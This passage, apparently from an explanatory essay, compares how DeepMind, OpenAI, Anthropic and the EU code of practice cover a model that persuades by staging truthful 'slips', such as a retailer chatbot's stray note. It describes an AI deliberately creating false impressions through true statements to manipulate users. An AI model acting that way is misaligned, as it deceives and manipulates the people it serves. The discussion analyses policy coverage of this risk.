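Developers aim their safety frameworks at much larger harms. Google DeepMind's threshold for harmful manipulation concerns models that could change beliefs and behaviour in high-stakes settings enough to cause severe, large-scale harm. A single truthful slip falls far below that threshold, but a model that was extremely persuasive partly because it staged such slips could reach it, since the threshold doesn't depend on whether the content is false.

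In April 2025, OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks that its Preparedness Framework tracks, and now covers it through its rules on how people may use its models and how the models should behave. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy stated in 2024 that persuasion was not yet understood well enough to include in its commitments, and Anthropic seems to have set no threshold for it since. A staged but truthful disclosure therefore falls outside both frameworks.

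Staging a disclosure falls under both companies' guidance on model behaviour. OpenAI's Model Spec tells models not to mislead users. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, rules out creating false impressions, even through true statements or misleading implications, which describes the stray note almost exactly. This guidance covers how a model should act but doesn't set a test it must pass before release.

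All three companies have also signed the EU's 2025 code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires them to assess the risk of harmful manipulation, including influence that people can't reasonably detect. The code focuses on manipulation of large populations and high-stakes decision-makers, so one retailer's chatbot would matter mainly as evidence of what the underlying model can do.
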